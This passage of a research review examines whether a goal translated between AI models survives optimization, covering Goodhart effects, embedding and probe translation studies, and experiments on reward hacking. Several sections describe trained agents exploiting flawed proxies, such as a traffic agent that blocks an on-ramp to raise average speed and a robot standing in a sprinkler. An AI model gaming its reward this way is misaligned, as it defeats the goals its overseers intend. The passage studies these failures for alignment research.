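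The penalty works much better when ratings have thin tails. If they instead exceeded x with probability e⁻ˣ, the same trick would raise the average rating by 10 but also raise the divergence to about 10.

In the heavy-tailed case, the policy gives its usual answers 99,999 times out of 100,000, so its intended utility hardly changes if that utility has a light tail. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", by which they mean that optimization achieves nothing, not that it causes a disaster. They acknowledge that training may not find such a policy, because other policies can score equally well.

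They also proved that if error and intended utility are independent and light-tailed, and the utility has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the average utility without limit. Under slightly stronger conditions, they found the same division between heavy and light tails for an optimizer that accepts any option rated above a threshold.

It also matters whether the error is independent of utility. In one of their examples, intended utility is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error is normal with standard deviation 2 for options whose utility is between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. This error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of utility. But the highest ratings come almost entirely from mediocre options with large errors, so the average utility of the selected options falls back to 0 as the selection threshold rises.

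Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. They plotted the models' ratings of 30,000 random token strings and 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The ratings of the chat model's texts looked approximately normal, as did the smaller reward model's ratings of random strings. The larger reward model's ratings of random strings were ambiguous but consistent with a light tail.

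They also searched for token sequences that the larger model would rate as highly as possible. A policy that used the best sequence 1 percent of the time would raise its average rating by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13. With the same divergence, a policy could instead pick from the top two in a million of the chat model's own texts, which would raise the rating far more.

This is fairly good evidence that the KL penalty isn't failing in this way for these models. It is weaker evidence about the errors themselves, because Kwa and colleagues measured ratings and inferred from them that the errors are probably light-tailed as well. A sample of 16,000 texts has only a 1.6 percent chance of including anything from a region with a probability of one in a million. Other researchers had also already found that optimizing small reward models too hard lowers the true quality of the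 answers, which independent, light-tailed errors would not explain. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on the intended utility.

### What shape a translation error might have

A translated utility function usually has a limited range. For example, if utility is linear and every embedding has length 1, no error can exceed 2. This rules out a strictly heavy tail, and so the arbitrarily high ratings in Kwa and colleagues' theorem. It still allows the rare bad region in the example at the start of this section, where no error exceeds 1. The root-mean-square error in that example is about 0.03, so an error of 1 is roughly 30 times as large. A normally distributed error with the same spread would reach 1 less than once in 10²⁰⁰ draws. In practice, the danger depends on whether large errors are more common than a normal distribution would predict, within the range that the optimizer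 can search.

A translator that is slightly inaccurate everywhere may produce normally distributed errors. With a linear utility function, the error in a state's rating is a weighted sum of the errors in hundreds or thousands of embedding dimensions. If these errors are small and nearly independent, their sum will be close to normal.

A translator that confuses a few concepts and gets the rest right makes many errors near zero and a few very large ones, as in de Blanc's corridor when the third square is counted from the left. The same happens if the old model lacks a distinction that matters in some rare situation.

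Independence is harder to defend for either kind of translator. When φ maps several new states to the same old state, they all receive the same translated utility, so the error rises by exactly as much as the intended utility falls, and the worst of these states is the most overrated. A limited range has a similar effect, since a state with the lowest possible utility can be overrated but never underrated. Neither fact shows that errors have the thickest tails in the worst states, as they do in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's construction, but both make it more likely.

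None of these theorems comes with a measurement of how a real translator's utility errors are distributed. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can know the tail of the error distribution in advance, because the error is the gap between a proxy and a goal that nobody can write down. They consider the strong Goodhart's law a plausible default for general-purpose AI and conclude that developers need to limit how far they optimize. Marklund and colleagues' result on constrained agents suggests that such a limit could still leave room for useful work.

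People can often judge an option without being able to write down their goal, so the claim that the tail is unknowable seems too strong. They can rate a random sample of states and compare these ratings with the translated ones, but the sample must be large. To be 95 percent sure that a bad region has a probability below 0.0001, testers need about 30,000 checks without finding an error. If δ is 0.1, even that would only support selection from about the top 0.1 percent.

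Testing the selected options directly takes much less work. If people check 30 options drawn at random from the top fraction that the optimizer will use, and find nothing wrong, they can be 95 percent sure that fewer than about 10 percent of the options in that fraction are bad, however small the fraction is. But they have to be able to recognize a bad option, and they have to repeat the test whenever the optimizer searches harder.

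## How accurate existing translators are, and where they fail

Researchers have translated between many pairs of real models, but rarely to transfer a goal. Some wanted to reuse interpretability tools on a new model, and others wanted to know how much an attacker could learn from a leaked database of embeddings. Their measurements show how accurate current translators are and which inputs they fail on.

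### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Much of this work starts from the Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024). The hypothesis holds that as neural networks grow, their representations become more alike and approach a shared statistical model of reality, even when one network learns from text and another from images. If this is right, good translation maps between capable models should exist, and they should improve as the models do.

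*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) surveys results from text, images, smell and brain recordings, and concludes that a robust common structure exists. In one study it cites, a program with no paired examples matched image classes to their names well enough to classify 51 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 10 percent for guessing. But the paper rejects the Platonic interpretation, since the common structure might come from the embedding algorithms, from the way human brains process information, or from conditions on Earth, where all the data originate. *Reality and Practice* also accepts the evidence of convergence, but holds that the shared geometry reflects human practice at a particular time and that this practice changes. On either view, two models may agree less about situations that people have rarely described, and a strong optimizer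 might well seek out such situations.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) questions how much models' representations converge. It shows that common similarity scores can be high even when two representations have nothing in common. For example, if two networks assign independent random vectors in 1,000 dimensions to the same 1,000 inputs, their CKA score is about 0.5 instead of 0. For a fixed number of inputs, this score rises with the number of dimensions, so wider networks look more alike. Deeper networks also look more alike, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which for two 32-layer networks is the highest of 1,024 scores.

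A single unusual input can raise CKA further. If both of these networks place the same input ten times as far from the centre as the others, CKA rises from about 0.5 to about 0.9, even though the other 999 inputs are still unrelated. This happens because an input's contribution grows with the fourth power of its distance from the centre. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) showed that CKA can also change a great deal while a network's behaviour hardly changes.

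To correct for width and depth, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the pairing of inputs between the two networks, recompute the score many times, and count the original score only if it exceeds what shuffling usually produces. After this correction, most of the convergence in global scores such as CKA disappears. Inputs that are close neighbours in one model still tend to be close neighbours in the other, even between image and text models, but the distances between those neighbours do not match.

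This makes the stability theorems less likely to apply, because they require distances to match. A map that preserves only neighbourhoods would put a translated state among roughly the right neighbours. That would be good enough if those neighbours had similar utilities, but not if they included both a statement and its negation.

### How vec2vec learns to translate

A more direct test is to build a translator and check where it sends each input. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this with vec2vec, which translates between text-embedding models. It learns from two collections of embeddings, one from each model, computed from different texts, so its training data never includes the same text embedded by both models.

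For each model, vec2vec has an input adapter that maps the model's embeddings into a shared space and an output adapter that maps them back out. A single network between the adapters serves all the models. To translate from model A to model B, vec2vec applies A's input adapter, the shared network and B's output adapter. Training combines four losses:

- **Adversarial loss.** Separate networks learn to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones, and the translator learns to make them fail. Other networks do the same in the shared space.
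- **Reconstruction loss.** An embedding that enters the shared space and returns to its own model should come back nearly unchanged.
- **Cycle-consistency loss.** An embedding translated to the other model and back should also come back nearly unchanged.
- **Vector space preservation loss.** The dot product of any two embeddings should stay about the same after translation.

The adversarial loss alone isn't enough to produce a correct translation. It requires only that the translations, as a group, look like the second model's embeddings, which would be true even if the translator gave every text the embedding of some other text. The cycle-consistency loss resembles de Blanc's requirement that φ and φ⁻¹ nearly undo each other. The last loss requires a near-isometry, but only on average over pairs of texts, so the theorems about uniform near-isometries don't apply. In a test on one pair of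 models, removing either the cycle-consistency loss or the last loss lowered the share of correct matches from 91 percent to zero.

Jha and colleagues trained each translator on a million short passages per model from Natural Questions, a dataset of search queries with answers from Wikipedia. Most of their tests used the text-embedding models gtr, gte, e5, stella and granite. These five models are small by current standards, with 109 to 278 million parameters. Gte, e5 and stella were built on the same base network, BERT.

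The tests used 65,536 other passages in batches of 8,192. Jha and colleagues report the mean cosine similarity between each translation and its correct target, and the top-1 accuracy, which is the share of translations whose nearest neighbour in the batch is the correct target. They also rank the candidates by closeness to each translation and report the mean rank of the correct target, which is 1 for a perfect translator and about 4,096 for random ordering.

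### What the mean cosine misses

Jha and colleagues compared vec2vec with optimal transport, which pairs the points in two sets so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. Optimal transport had an advantage because it was given the correct target embeddings in an unknown order. The table gives the results for translating from gtr to e5.

| Translator | Mean cosine | Top-1 accuracy | Mean rank |
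|---|---|---|---|
| vec2vec | 0.83 | 0.84 | 2.9 |
| Optimal transport | 0.83 | 0.00 | 3,888 |

The mean cosines are equal, but vec2vec usually finds the right passage, while optimal transport does hardly better than chance.

A translator can achieve a high mean cosine without using any information about the text. Suppose it ignores its input and always returns the average of the target embeddings, rescaled to length 1. If each target embedding has length 1 and their average has length m, the mean cosine is m. Embeddings from one model often point in similar directions, so m can be large. The optimal-transport translations probably come close to this case, because each is a weighted average of candidate embeddings. A translator that always returned the same vector would give every state the same utility, so an optimizer couldn't use that utility to choose between states.

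Top-1 accuracy is more informative, but it counts a near miss and a complete failure equally. From gte to e5, vec2vec has a top-1 accuracy of 0.99 and a mean rank of 5.2, so the 1 percent of passages it misses must have an average rank of about 420 (at least 280, allowing for rounding in the published accuracy). From gtr to e5, it misses 16 percent of passages, but their average rank is only about 13, so the more accurate translator makes worse errors when it misses. With the gte-to-e5 translator, a search over 100 random passages has a 63 percent chance of including at least one miss, though a miss would mislead an optimizer only if it made the passage look better than it is.

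### Medical records

Jha and colleagues also tested their translators on 800 tweets and 8,192 hospital records, without retraining. The results from granite to gte were as follows.

| Texts | Mean cosine | Top-1 accuracy | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.87 | 0.95 | 1.2 of 8,192 |
| Tweets | 0.85 | 0.95 | 1.3 of 800 |
| Medical records | 0.85 | 0.08 | 346 of 8,192 |

The translator has the same mean cosine on tweets and medical records, but it works well on tweets and fails on medical records. Optimal transport had a higher mean cosine on the medical records, 0.92, but its top-1 accuracy was 0.00. Across all 14 pairs with different base networks, the translator's top-1 accuracy ranged from 0.82 to 1.00 on Natural Questions and from 0.01 to 0.60 on medical records.

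The translator from granite may confuse patients whose records are nearly interchangeable, since medical records resemble one another much more than encyclopedia passages do. But the translator from stella to gte found the right record every time, so the records can be told apart in gte's space, and an accurate enough translation from granite would have succeeded. Vec2vec deserves little credit for the stella result, because a stella vector copied into gte's space without any translation also finds the right record every time.

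The translations also lose much of the information about disease. Jha and colleagues tested this by checking whether the ten disease descriptions closest to each record's embedding included a correct one. Genuine gte embeddings passed essentially every time. Embeddings translated from granite passed 36 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for untranslated ones. Across the 14 pairs with different base networks, the pass rate after translation ranged from 9 to 36 percent. The translator's errors therefore go beyond swapping patients who have the same illness. They still aren't random, since the correct record's mean rank of 346 puts it in about the closest 4 percent.

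For some pairs of models, vec2vec raises the mean cosine similarity but makes the matches less accurate. On medical records, copying e5 vectors unchanged into gte's space gives a mean cosine of 0.69 and finds the right match 98 percent of the time. Translating them with vec2vec raises the mean cosine to 0.87 but lowers the share of right matches to 60 percent. Choosing between the two methods by mean cosine would therefore favor the one that finds fewer right matches.

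Jha and colleagues interpret their results more favourably, describing vec2vec as robust to inputs that are sometimes very far from its training data. They point out that when models have different base networks, disease inference works better with translated vectors than with untranslated ones, often by a wide margin. Translation also preserves the meaning of terms such as "alveolar periostitis", which never appears in the training data.

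Their main concern is privacy, and for that purpose the favourable interpretation is reasonable. An attacker who can infer a disease from a third of stolen records has done serious damage. For some pairs of models, an existing method for recovering text from embeddings extracted information from as many as 80 percent of translated emails. However, an attacker benefits from every success and loses little when a translation fails, whereas an optimizer can lose nearly everything from one failure if the translation overrates a bad state enough to rank it highest.

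Translation into CLIP, an embedding model trained on images as well as text, was less accurate even on Natural Questions, with top-1 accuracy between 0.00 and 0.35 for the five source models. These results support a geometry shared between text and images less strongly than the results for text alone would suggest.

### A linear translator

Training vec2vec takes one to seven days on a GPU and often fails. Of 15 runs between two unrelated models, only three reached a top-1 accuracy of 80 percent in the allotted time. *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) replaces vec2vec with a linear method that takes less than ten minutes on a CPU and needs 60,000 texts instead of two million.

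The method first subtracts the average embedding from each collection and rescales every vector to length 1. It then groups each collection into 20 clusters and tries to pair the clusters across models so that the similarities among one model's clusters best agree with those among the other's. A text's similarities to the paired clusters can then be compared across models. The method uses these similarities to find approximate counterparts for every text, and fits a rotation by Procrustes alignment. It repeats the clustering and pairing 30 times to average out bad pairings, then refines the map over many rounds.

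Top-1 accuracy on Natural Questions ranged from 0.96 to 1.00 over all 20 ordered pairs of the five models, and no mean rank exceeded 1.10. A distance-preserving map can reverse values, as when a reflection of the square swapped health with illness. But the method finds the correct rotation using only similarities, so the arrangement of topics in real embeddings seems irregular enough to rule out large-scale reversals. The method might still reverse a distinction between concepts that lie close together. Dar didn't test it on medical records or any other new domain, so we don't know whether it shares vec2vec's weakness there.

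Dar warns that cosine similarity can be misleading, and measures it after subtracting the average vector, which makes up a large part of every embedding. By this stricter measure, mean cosine similarities are only 0.49 to 0.71. Translation from gtr to e5 has a mean of 0.49 and a top-1 accuracy of 0.98.

A translator can find nearly every target even when its vectors are far from accurate. A cosine of 0.49 between a translated vector and its target corresponds to an angle of about 60 degrees. With hundreds of dimensions and 8,192 passages, a vector that far off is usually still closer to its target than to any other passage's vector.

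If the utility function is linear, the correlation between translated and intended utility, averaged over all the directions in which the utility might point, roughly equals the centred mean cosine, which is about 0.5 from gtr to e5. Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem gives no guarantee at that level. If ratings are normally distributed, a correlation below about 0.6 doesn't guarantee any gain, however weakly the optimizer selects. The correlation is probably higher for directions in which the embeddings vary more.

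Dar's method resembles earlier ones for translating words between languages. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues learned a linear map between two languages' word embeddings from a small dictionary. Later methods did without the dictionary by assuming that the two spaces have nearly the same shape. In *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (2018), Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić tested one such method. It did much worse on languages with complex word forms, such as Finnish, and also when the two languages' texts came from different domains or when different algorithms produced the embeddings. Adding a few words spelled identically in both languages as known correspondences made it more reliable.

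### Moving probes between language models

Other researchers translate the internal activations of language models. A direction in activation space can serve as a probe, which scores how strongly a concept is present, or as a steering direction, which researchers add to the activations to push the model's output towards the concept.

Moving a probe between models is mathematically the same as moving a linear utility function. To use model A's probe on model B, researchers map B's activations into A's space and apply the probe there. This computes U∘φ, where φ is the map and U is the probe. The same math applies to reward models because, according to *reward-lens* (2026), a reward model's output head is a single linear function of the network's hidden state.

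Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, moved probes and steering directions between three language models of 8 to 12 billion parameters from different developers. To do this, they fitted linear maps on 12,800 neutral Wikipedia texts. They moved two concepts: truthfulness, with true and false answers to the same questions as examples, and sentiment, with positive and negative reviews.

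A transferred probe kept 81 to 91 percent of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probe. Each model's own probe scored a random positive example above a random negative one 96 to 98 percent of the time. A transferred probe did so roughly 87 to 94 percent of the time, so it misordered about three times as many pairs. Steering directions kept 44 to 93 percent of their effect, and transferred less well than probes in 11 of 12 cases. The probe results are more relevant here because a translated utility function only has to rate states.

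The maps explained 48 to 70 percent of the variance in activations for neutral text, but only 13 to 47 percent for the relevant texts, which were about truthfulness and sentiment. The probes still worked because a probe depends on a single direction, and a map can be accurate enough in that direction even if it is poor in most others. A utility function that depended on many directions would be less likely to transfer as well.

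### Errors by domain and rarity

In *Thinking in Different Spaces*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) measured how well a map fitted on one kind of text works on another. They used 20 pairs of language models, a set of questions about common misconceptions and a set of arithmetic word problems. They scored the maps by R², the share of variance explained, which is 0 for a map that always predicts the average and negative for one that does worse.

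| Map fitted on | Mean R² on the same kind of question | Mean R² on the other kind |
|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions | 0.34 | −3.83 |
| Arithmetic | 0.26 | −1.73 |

An R² of −3.83 means the map's squared errors are nearly five times as large as if it had always predicted the average. All 20 pairs failed in both directions. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that verbal and mathematical reasoning occupy separate subspaces of a model's activations.

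A simpler explanation is that each of these maps was fitted on only 200 questions. Those questions can't show how activations shift when the text changes from trivia to arithmetic, and missing that shift alone could make R² strongly negative. Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps on 64 times as many texts, which were also more varied, and those maps did worse on unfamiliar material but never this badly. Both results suggest that a translator needs training data from every domain in which an optimizer might search.

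Armstrong and colleagues also tried to correct one model's wrong answers by replacing its activations with activations translated from another model, or by blending the two. The pairs with the best-fitting maps did not have the most corrections, and the correlation between fit and corrections was −0.07. This is weak evidence that fit doesn't matter, because the best fit for each pair ranged only from 0.62 to 0.68.

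They also report that maps limited to a rotation fit worse than maps trained on shuffled data. Dar got excellent results with near-rotations, but only after subtracting the average vector. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that language and vision models agree approximately up to a rotation. So whether a rotation is enough seems to depend on which vectors researchers compare and how they prepare them.

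The clearest evidence on rarity comes from *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025). They used ordinary web text to fit linear maps between Gemma models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. They then computed steering vectors that make a model answer English prompts in another language, and moved these vectors between the models. The table shows the share of answers in the intended language for a selection of the 20 languages. Each model could be steered towards all of these languages with its own vectors.

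| Language | Small model, own vector | Small model, translated vector | Large model, own vector | Large model, translated vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 79% | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 74% | 69% | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 69% | 48% | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 85% | 48% | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 42% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Estonian | 28% | 1% | 36% | 0% |

Translation works almost perfectly for German and fails for Czech and Estonian. Each model's own Czech vector works, so both models must represent Czech, and the failure comes from the map between them. Over all 20 languages, translated vectors succeed in the small model 29 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for its own vectors. Most languages transfer either well or hardly at all, so few are close to that average. Chen and colleagues found that transfer works better for languages that appear more often in web text.

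A model's own vector isn't always a good standard for judging a translated one. In French, for example, the translated vector worked 69 percent of the time, compared with only 9 percent for the large model's own vector. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) also describes using small models' steering vectors to steer larger ones.

Chen and colleagues found the same split among thousands of finer-grained features, each a direction that responds to one kind of text. Features for sentence structure, such as one for the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently, while some features for meaning transferred very well and others very poorly. A utility function over human concerns would depend mainly on meaning. Its errors may therefore be concentrated in a few badly translated concepts instead of spread evenly, and strong selection does the most damage when errors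 are concentrated.

Even when a concept transfers, the second model may give it a different weight. *SteerRM* (2026) describes a method for reducing reward models' bias towards certain formatting. The method finds the features that respond to formatting in one reward model and suppresses the same features in five others. The models shared these features, but the features' contribution to the final score varied. In one of the five, suppressing them raised accuracy on hard comparisons from 47.5 to 56.1 percent, but lowered it on easy ones from 87.8 to 75.9 percent and slightly lowered the average.

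### Translated goals under optimization

These studies measure retrieval, classification or changes in behaviour, averaged over inputs chosen in advance. None has a system search for the inputs that a translated function rates highest.

Armstrong and colleagues varied the strength of their corrections on arithmetic problems. The corrections nearly always worked best at the weakest setting they tried, where translated activations made up a quarter of the blend. The method corrected nothing when they made up 80 percent or more. Translation error may not be the cause, because strong interventions can disrupt a model even when the vector is accurate.

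Researchers could probably use existing tools to test directly whether translation errors are harmful. They could move a reward model's output head to a second model, use it to pick the best of N answers, and score each pick with the original reward model as N increases. If the errors were harmless, the scores would keep rising.

Sadeghi and Becker's figures aren't enough to predict the result of optimization. The share of pairs that a probe orders correctly, like a correlation, doesn't show whether the probe's errors fall among the highest-scoring answers, which are the ones an optimizer picks.

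## Experiments with imperfect goals and mismatched concepts

A translated utility function is an imperfect goal whose errors come from mismatched concepts. Controlled experiments have studied imperfect goals and mismatched concepts, but mostly separately. Some trained agents on a proxy and measured how much of the real goal the agents failed to achieve. In others, machines learned people's values while representing the situation differently from those people. None of the experiments transferred a utility function between two trained models, so the results apply to translation only by analogy.

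### Five proxies under optimization

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their theorem about correlated proxies on five simulated tasks. Each task has a base policy (a sensible existing way of doing the job) and a proxy that correlates with the true reward in the situations this policy reaches. They trained agents on the proxy and then measured the true reward, which the agents never saw.

In the traffic task, the agent controls a few of the cars where an on-ramp joins a highway, and simulated human drivers control the rest. The true reward is higher when the average commute is shorter, and the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. The base policy imitates a standard model of human driving. In the glucose task, the agent gives insulin to simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The true reward measures the risk to the patient's health, while the proxy prioritizes the cost of insulin.

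In the language task, Laidlaw and colleagues train a model with 1.4 billion parameters to write answers that a small reward model rates highly. A reward model more than 100 times as large stands in for the true reward, as in 2022 work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. Laidlaw and colleagues did not use the larger reward model for training because they found that enough optimization could exploit it too.

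In the pandemic task, the agent sets lockdown rules, and the proxy leaves out their political cost. In the last task, a robot waters tomatoes on a small grid, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where every plant looks watered.

The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, in thousands for traffic and glucose. Higher is better. The restrained agent receives a penalty for reaching situations much more often than the base policy does.

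| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with restraint | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In all five tasks, training on the proxy alone did worse than the base policy, while training on the same proxy with restraint did better. The restrained agent achieved about 85 percent of the improvement from training on the true reward in the traffic and glucose tasks, but only 11 percent in the pandemic task. Restraint keeps an agent where the proxy and the goal agree, but it can't make the agent account for something the proxy leaves out.

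The gain in the language task is also small. Another language model chose the restrained model's answer over the base model's in about 53 percent of comparisons.

These experiments show that a proxy can pass a reasonable test on ordinary behaviour and still lead an optimizer to a result many times worse than continuing that behaviour. They don't show how often a correlated proxy fails, because three of the tasks came from an earlier collection of reward-hacking examples, and Laidlaw and colleagues adjusted the training settings so that unrestrained agents would exploit the proxy.

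### The car on the on-ramp

The unrestrained traffic agent stops a car on the on-ramp and leaves it there. The cars behind it can't move, but the cars on the highway no longer have to slow down for anyone merging, so the average speed rises. Meanwhile the blocked drivers' commutes get longer without limit.

Average speed is a good proxy for short commutes as long as everybody keeps moving. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the states where the proxy fails are very rare in the base distribution and add almost nothing to the average error. A tester who sampled ordinary traffic would be very unlikely to see one.

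In best-of-N selection, the optimizer can pick a bad option only if one appears in its random sample. A driving agent can bring about the bad state with one action and then stay in it, so its effective selection strength is much greater than the number of options at any single step suggests.

Laidlaw and colleagues also proved that if the proxy's mean squared error is at most a fraction ε of the variance of the true reward, the correlation between them is at least 1 − ε. Keeping the error below 1 percent of the variance guarantees a correlation of at least 0.99. Someone who has measured only a translation's average error can use this bound to apply the theorem on correlated proxies. But with a correlation of 0.99, that theorem stops guaranteeing any gain once an agent optimizes to about the top 0.2 percent of options, and an agent that parks on the ramp permanently has optimized far past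 that point.

### How much restraint the agents needed

To apply the penalty, Laidlaw and colleagues had to estimate the ratio between how often the agent reaches each situation and how often the base policy does. They estimated it from the output of a second network, called a discriminator, which they trained to tell situations in the agent's runs from those in the base policy's. The penalty they recommend grows in proportion to this ratio, while a Kullback-Leibler penalty grows only with its logarithm. If the agent goes from reaching a situation 10 times as often as the base policy to 1,000 times as often, the first penalty rises a hundredfold and the second triples.

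Applying the penalty to situations as well as actions matters. In the glucose task, an agent can give slightly less insulin at every step. Each dose looks normal, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. The best agent with a penalty on actions alone scored −73.4, no better than the base policy.

Laidlaw and colleagues repeated the training at many penalty strengths. The next table shows some of the results, in thousands, and gives each strength as a multiple of the best setting for that task.

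| Penalty strength | Traffic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −58.2 | −127.0 |
| 0.25 | −54.4 | −93.3 |
| 0.5 | −1.35 | −55.2 |
| 1 | −1.15 | −47.5 |
| 2.5 | −1.38 | −50.9 |
| 5 | −1.85 | −113.3 |
| Base policy | −2.28 | −72.6 |

In traffic, the result collapses when the penalty is somewhere between half and a quarter of its best strength. The median at half strength is still good, but the standard deviation across the five runs is about 30, which is what two collapsed runs would produce. A designer who trained only one agent at half strength could easily have got a good one and concluded that the setting was safe. In glucose, the result worsens gradually as the penalty weakens.

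Results in the language task were similar to those in the traffic task. Making the penalty ten times weaker than the best setting lowered the true reward from 16.94 to 9.20, about as low as with no penalty. Making it ten times stronger lowered the reward only to 16.71. In these two tasks, then, too strong a penalty did much less harm than too weak a one. In the glucose task, however, a penalty five times too strong gave a worse result than the base policy.

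All these "best" settings come from comparing true rewards. Someone with only a translated utility function can't make that comparison and would have to choose the penalty from an estimate of the correlation.

### Training against the worst goal a proxy allows

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) presents a training method that assumes only that the true goal has a correlation r with the proxy under the base policy. Many goals satisfy that condition, and the method trains the agent to do as well as possible in the worst case among them.

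They found a formula for this worst case. Let g be the agent's gain on the proxy, in standard deviations, and let χ² be the chi-squared divergence between the agent's situations and the base policy's. The worst possible gain on the true goal is then

r g − √((1 − r²)(χ² − g²)).

This is slightly better than the guarantee from the theorem on correlated proxies. If ratings are normal and r is 0.99, an optimizer that picks from the top 1 percent gains at least 1.29 standard deviations by the new formula and 1.27 by the old one. But both formulas give zero when g² equals (1 − r²)χ², so the new one doesn't guarantee a gain under any stronger selection than the old one does.

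Liu and colleagues ran their method on the same five tasks and compared it with the earlier restraint. The table covers four of the tasks. The true rewards are given in each task's own units, and the traffic scale differs from the one above. The worst cases are given in standard deviations of the reward under the base policy.

| Task | Base policy | True reward, earlier method | True reward, new method | Worst case, earlier method | Worst case, new method |
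|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Language model | 16.0 | 16.5 | 16.3 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

The new method gives much better worst cases with a modest loss in the traffic and language tasks, and its agents earn more true reward than the base policy in all four tasks. Their worst cases are still negative, while the base policy's is exactly zero because the method scales every candidate goal to average zero under that policy. So none of these agents was guaranteed to do better than the base policy, although all those trained by the new method did. Perfect training would never produce a negative worst case, since the agent could always copy the base policy, so the negative figures also show that the training fell short of its objective.

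The worst-case scores also exclude states that the base policy never visits, because a correlation under the base policy can't cover them. Liu and colleagues reported separately how often each agent visited those states. In the traffic experiment, the earlier method's agent spent about 0.04 percent of its time in them, and the new method's agent spent no detectable time there.

Part of the difference comes from the discriminator. Liu and colleagues found that its loss in the earlier traffic code stayed at about 1.4, the same as guessing. Laidlaw and colleagues had checked theirs in the glucose task and found it accurate, so the fault may affect only some tasks. Training the discriminator properly made its estimate of rarity more accurate and halved the time that the earlier method's traffic agent spent in unvisited states, but lowered the true reward from −666 to −799.

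A second version of the method gives the result most relevant to translation. It assumes that the true goal is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars, and that only the weights are uncertain. Because this leaves far fewer goals to guard against, the worst case became positive, at 0.20 standard deviations in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic task. Liu and colleagues then recomputed the worst case using the features of the true goal, some of which the agent didn't have in training. In traffic, commute time replaced speed, and the pandemic goal gained a political cost. The worst cases fell to −0.12 in traffic and −0.17 in the pandemic task.

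Liu and colleagues call the errors in these two proxies "ontological" because the proxies express the right general goal through different or incomplete features. A translation map can introduce the same kind of error. The agent had a guarantee when only the weights were in doubt, but lost it when a concept was wrong or missing. A similar distinction appears in the theorems on budgets and omitted attributes.

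### Inferring values through the wrong concepts

In these experiments the designers knew the true goal and deliberately chose a flawed proxy. A learner can also acquire a flawed goal by observing people and misunderstanding how those people see their situation. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a person standing in a bike lane. An observer who assumes the person knows what a bike lane is may conclude that they want to be hit by a bicycle.

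They studied inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer a reward function from behaviour. The standard method considers many possible reward functions and asks how likely the observed path would be under each:

P(reward | path) ∝ P(path | reward) × P(reward).

It calculates the likelihood of the path from the true layout of the environment, so it assumes that the person knows the layout too. Rane and colleagues added the person's own simplified picture of the situation, which they call a construal, as a second unknown:

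P(reward, construal | path) ∝ P(path | reward, construal) × P(reward, construal).

The experiments tested both methods on three small mazes. Each maze has a pink goal, a yellow goal and several square blocks. Some blocks contain a light-blue notch that a walker can pass through, but not every walker notices the notches. In two of the mazes, a walker can reach the pink goal only by using them.

One simulated walker preferred pink but didn't know about the notches. It reached pink in the first maze and settled for yellow in the other two. The standard method inferred with high confidence that the walker preferred yellow. The method that also inferred the construal identified the preference correctly.

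More data of the same kind would have strengthened the standard method's wrong conclusion, because the method makes the same error in every maze with an enclosed goal. Suppose each path shifts the odds ninefold towards the goal that the walker visited. The odds in favour of yellow are then 9 to 1 after the three paths, and more than 3 billion to 1 after 30 paths in the same proportions.

There were four kinds of walker, one for each combination of preference and knowledge. The standard method inferred the right preference for the other three, including the walker who preferred yellow and didn't know about the notches. That walker's behaviour happens to fit the wrong assumption. A test made up mostly of such cases would not have revealed the fault.

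Rane and colleagues then showed the same paths to 100 people and asked what each walker preferred and whether the walker knew about the notches. The table shows the share who inferred the preference correctly.

| Walker | Correct |
|---|---|
| Knows about notches, prefers pink | 99% |
| Knows about notches, prefers yellow | 98% |
| Doesn't know, prefers yellow | 98% |
| Doesn't know, prefers pink | 70% |

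The instructions had explained that a walker might overlook the notches and think a goal was out of reach, and the participants had practised first. Even so, nearly a third got the hard case wrong. The participants' inferences correlated at 0.97 with the joint method's and at 0.76 with the standard method's. Each correlation rests on only four scenarios, so the difference between them is weak evidence that people can allow for a walker's ignorance. The answers to the hard case are better evidence that they can, at least when the instructions mention it.

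Rane and colleagues also give a bound on how much reward a learner can lose by ignoring construals. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the agent discounts each future step by a factor γ, the loss is at most

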